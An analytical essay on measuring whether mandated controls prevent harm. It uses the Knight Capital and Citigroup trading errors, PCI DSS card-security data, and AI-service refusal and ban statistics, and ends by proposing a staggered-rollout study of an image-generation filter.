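Knight, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012. A technician had copied new software to only seven of the eight servers in its order router, the system that splits large orders into smaller ones and sends them out for trading. The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a new type of order activated it. The old code no longer kept track of how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million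 trades in 154 stocks.

Knight had controls against erroneous orders, but those controls checked orders before they reached the router, which caused the error. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

Knight's unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. At the average pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second, so an automatic stop tied to that limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss.

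Staff also had a chance to prevent it. Before the market opened, Knight's software sent them 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After trading began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule, so the loss is not evidence that the rule fails when brokers follow it. (Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.) The case illustrates how a company can wrongly believe it complies. Before the rule took effect, Knight had assessed its controls mostly by listing the ones it had and confirming that they worked, which can't reveal missing controls. The chief executive later signed a certificate that, through a drafting error, confirmed only that Knight had "processes"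 to comply.

### The Citigroup order of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for units instead of value, creating an order to sell shares worth $444 billion. UK rules, like the American rule, require firms to have effective systems for preventing erroneous orders. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through the firm's controls.

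| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks, which traders can't override, stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended orders after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

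The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares. About 99.7% of the basket's value never sold, which is a very good result when measured by blocked outputs, but the amount sold was still 24 times what the trader had intended. Citigroup lost $48 million, and within five minutes an index of European shares stood just over 4% below its previous close.

The controls weren't responsible for the whole 99.7% either. The trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the day. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 14 minutes, when the algorithm had sold about 0.7% of the $189 billion that reached it. At the same rate, the $255 billion stopped earlier would have added about $1.9 billion in sales. This is a rough estimate, since later controls might also have suspended those orders, but it suggests that the early blocks more than halved the damage.

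Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its hard blocks checked each stock separately, with a limit of $2 billion per stock, much as a filter without memory checks one message at a time. The equivalent desk in New York had had a block on the total since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA concluded that such a block in London would have cancelled the entire order.

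The trader saw a single pop-up listing 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings, which the trader overrode all at once. One soft warning concerned the basket's total value, but a data feed had failed, so the warning listed the total as unavailable. The same failure had made the order screen show a value of minus 58 million, close to the number the trader expected. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the correct remaining total of about $196 billion.

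The people monitoring trades did no better. The team responsible was on leave, and its replacements didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts about large orders. They were phoning other desks and reading newswires to find out why prices were falling. A second team's software had filtered out all but eight of those alerts, and the team's email about the problem arrived 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

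Citigroup had earlier warnings of its own. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders in Europe had good reason to override soft blocks. In May 2021 a software bug switched off the check for duplicate orders that should have raised the alarm. The firm sent out about 600 orders a second until it had generated more than a million, and the exchange noticed the problem before the firm did.

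The two regulators together fined the firm £61.6 million. Companies that use AI agents can probably learn more from the contrast between the desks than from the fine. A shop that requires approval for single refunds above €500 but doesn't limit the daily total has the same kind of control as the London desk.

### Evidence on the trading rules as a whole

The Knight and Citigroup cases show how particular controls fail, but not how much harm the rules prevent. Regulators publish long notices about orders that got past the controls. They publish none when a control blocks an order in full, even one for $444 billion, so the public record leaves out most of the cases where controls worked.

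Some firms still don't fully comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, lists firms that set unreasonable limits, exempted some types of order, or relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked. The page doesn't give the share of firms with these faults.

One study, *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021), did measure an effect of the rule. It examined the final part, which took effect in November 2011 and made brokers check customers' orders against credit and capital limits before sending them to market. The checks slowed orders slightly and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Firms that offer to buy and sell shares then had time to update their prices, and trading became cheaper for everyone else. This benefited the public, but the benefit came from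 the delay and doesn't show that brokers sent fewer mistaken orders.

### Card payments

PCI DSS is a payment card industry security standard for businesses that handle card data. Since 31 March 2025 it has required them to protect public web applications with an automated system that detects and prevents attacks, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How should PCI DSS v4.x requirements noted as superseded by another requirement*. The system must either block attacks or raise an alert that someone investigates immediately, according to WithPCI, an unofficial copy of the standard.

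Compliance figures for the standard as a whole depend heavily on the measure. In Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), the share of organisations that met every requirement at a check some months before their annual assessment fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2023. But the average share of required controls that were missing also fell, from 5.8% to 4.5%. Verizon suggests that the work of moving to a new version of the standard contributed to the drop in full compliance.

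The samples may also be small. Verizon's main percentages for 2023 are all consistent with a sample of 63 organisations, in which case 14.3% would be nine organisations. The series ends before the 2025 requirement took effect.

Information Security Buzz says Verizon's 2017 report found that none of the organisations whose card breaches Verizon had investigated was fully compliant at the time. This doesn't prove that full compliance makes a company safe, because there are at least two other explanations.

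After a breach, investigators expect to find a failure, and they search a long list of requirements until they find one the company didn't meet. The same search at a company without a breach might also find an unmet requirement. Companies that comply fully probably also have more money and better security staff, who would prevent some breaches whatever the standard required.

When full compliance is rare, the finding that breached companies were non-compliant is also weaker evidence that compliance prevents breaches. If compliance made no difference, ten breached companies would all be non-compliant about 21% of the time at the 2023 compliance rate, but only about 0.03% of the time at the 2016 rate. The rarity of full compliance therefore can't explain the 2017 result, though hindsight might.

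A comparison over time avoids some of these problems but has others. Thieves often steal card numbers by hiding malicious code in a shop's checkout page, a technique called e-skimming. Recorded Future counted more than 10,500 active infections in 2025 and concluded that the impact of these attacks did not appear to fall after the new requirements took effect. Makhani's *How to Spot and Stop E-Skimming Before It Hijacks Your Customers* cites the company's 2024 figure of more than 11,000 infected shopping sites, nearly 300% more than the year before, which implies roughly 2,800 in 2023.

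If these counts are comparable, infections fell by about 5% from 2024 to 2025 but were still nearly four times as common as in 2023. The 2024 figure is a poor baseline because a software vulnerability called CosmicSting caused a spike that year. Several requirements also took effect together, including one to keep a list of the scripts on payment pages, so even a clear fall wouldn't have shown which of them worked. The counts also don't separate shops that had installed the required protection from those that had ignored it.

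Controls also appear to shift some theft to other methods. According to *Digital skimmer hits global supermarket chain*, by the security vendor Sansec, thieves have responded to well-protected payment forms by showing customers a fake form before passing them on to the real one. Sansec adds that generative AI lets thieves produce convincing fakes in any language within minutes.

The market for stolen cards has adapted too. Recorded Future found 34 million fewer stolen card records for sale on criminal marketplaces in 2025 than in 2024, partly because police had shut or disrupted several of them. Over the same period, the number of records that criminals gave away rose by 26%, or about 29 million. These weren't necessarily the same cards, but the combined number for sale and given away hardly changed. Most of the smaller marketplaces that lost a website carried on at a related address.

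### Evidence from AI services

The figures that AI companies publish about their controls mostly record what those controls do. Anthropic's refusal rates show how often its classifiers stop a reply, but not what people do after a refusal. Misuse reports that count banned accounts likewise do not show what people do after a ban. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's first ChatGPT account would count as a successful ban, although the shooter later used a second account. California's annual counts of crisis referrals also will not show whether users came to less harm.

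Ray's experiment on agents comes closer to measuring whether controls reduce harm, because it ran the same tasks with and without a check on tool calls. Its results therefore include the attacks that succeeded only because of the blocking, which a count of blocked calls leaves out. But the attacks were part of a test, so the experiment can't show whether a real attacker who failed would have tried another company's agent.

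Fake intimate images should be easier to study, because outsiders can count those posted publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's count of child sexual abuse images from Grok could serve as a baseline. Repeating it with the same method after X's changes of January 2026 would show whether fewer of these images were reaching the platform, but not whether users had moved to private channels or other generators. The EU's ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so it is too early to measure its effect.

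None of these figures compares the harm to people with and without a legally required control. Until such comparisons exist, the older industries offer a rough guide. A control on an agent's own mistakes, such as a hold on large refunds, should prevent harm roughly in proportion to what it blocks, if it also covers the combined total of smaller refunds. For a filter against determined misuse, the number of blocked requests is better treated as an upper limit on the harm that the blocking itself prevents.

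### A study that could measure the effect

A provider could test a stronger filter by introducing it in stages. Suppose an image generator operates in twelve similar countries. Six of them, chosen at random, get the new filter in January, and the other six get it in July. From January to June, the second six show what would have happened without the filter, including any rise in reports because a scandal in the news made victims everywhere more likely to come forward.

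The measure of harm should come from outside the company. One option is the number of people who contact victims' helplines about fake intimate images. Say that monthly reports fall from 200 to 150 in the countries with the new filter, and from 200 to 180 in the others. The estimated effect is

(150 − 200) − (180 − 200) = −30

A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the filter with 50 fewer reports a month instead of 30.

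Even a drop of 30 reports a month could be chance if the comparison uses only one month of data before the change and one after, because the margin of error is then about 53 reports either way. With six months on each side, the estimate is 180 fewer reports, give or take 130, which is enough to suggest a real effect but not to measure it closely. The true margin would be wider, because one offender can have many victims.

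To track displacement, the researchers would need to know where the images came from. The machine-readable marks that Article 50 requires might help if they identify the generator as well as showing that an image is artificial. If images from this provider fell by 40 a month while images from other sources rose by 10, displacement would have offset a quarter of the apparent benefit. Images from downloaded models may carry no mark, so a rise in unmarked images would also be worth investigating.

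Users can disguise their location to avoid the new filter or target victims in another country, and both would make the filter look less effective than it is.

The researchers would also need the provider's logs to confirm that the filter ran in the right countries from the right dates. If a wrong setting had left it off in the mobile app, a disappointing result would be due to that setting rather than the filter. Logs of times, countries and the filter's decisions would be enough, so nobody would have to read users' prompts.

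The law limits what a provider can test by introducing safeguards in some countries before others. Under the EU's ban, a provider can't leave half its countries with inadequate safeguards for the sake of an experiment, so it could stagger only improvements beyond the legal minimum. Legislators can also stagger a rule, sometimes by accident. California has required crisis protocols for companion chatbots since January 2026, so researchers could compare its users with those in states that have no such law. The comparison works only if companies behave differently in California. If a company runs one protocol nationwide because that is simpler, it has no users without the protocol to serve as a comparison group.
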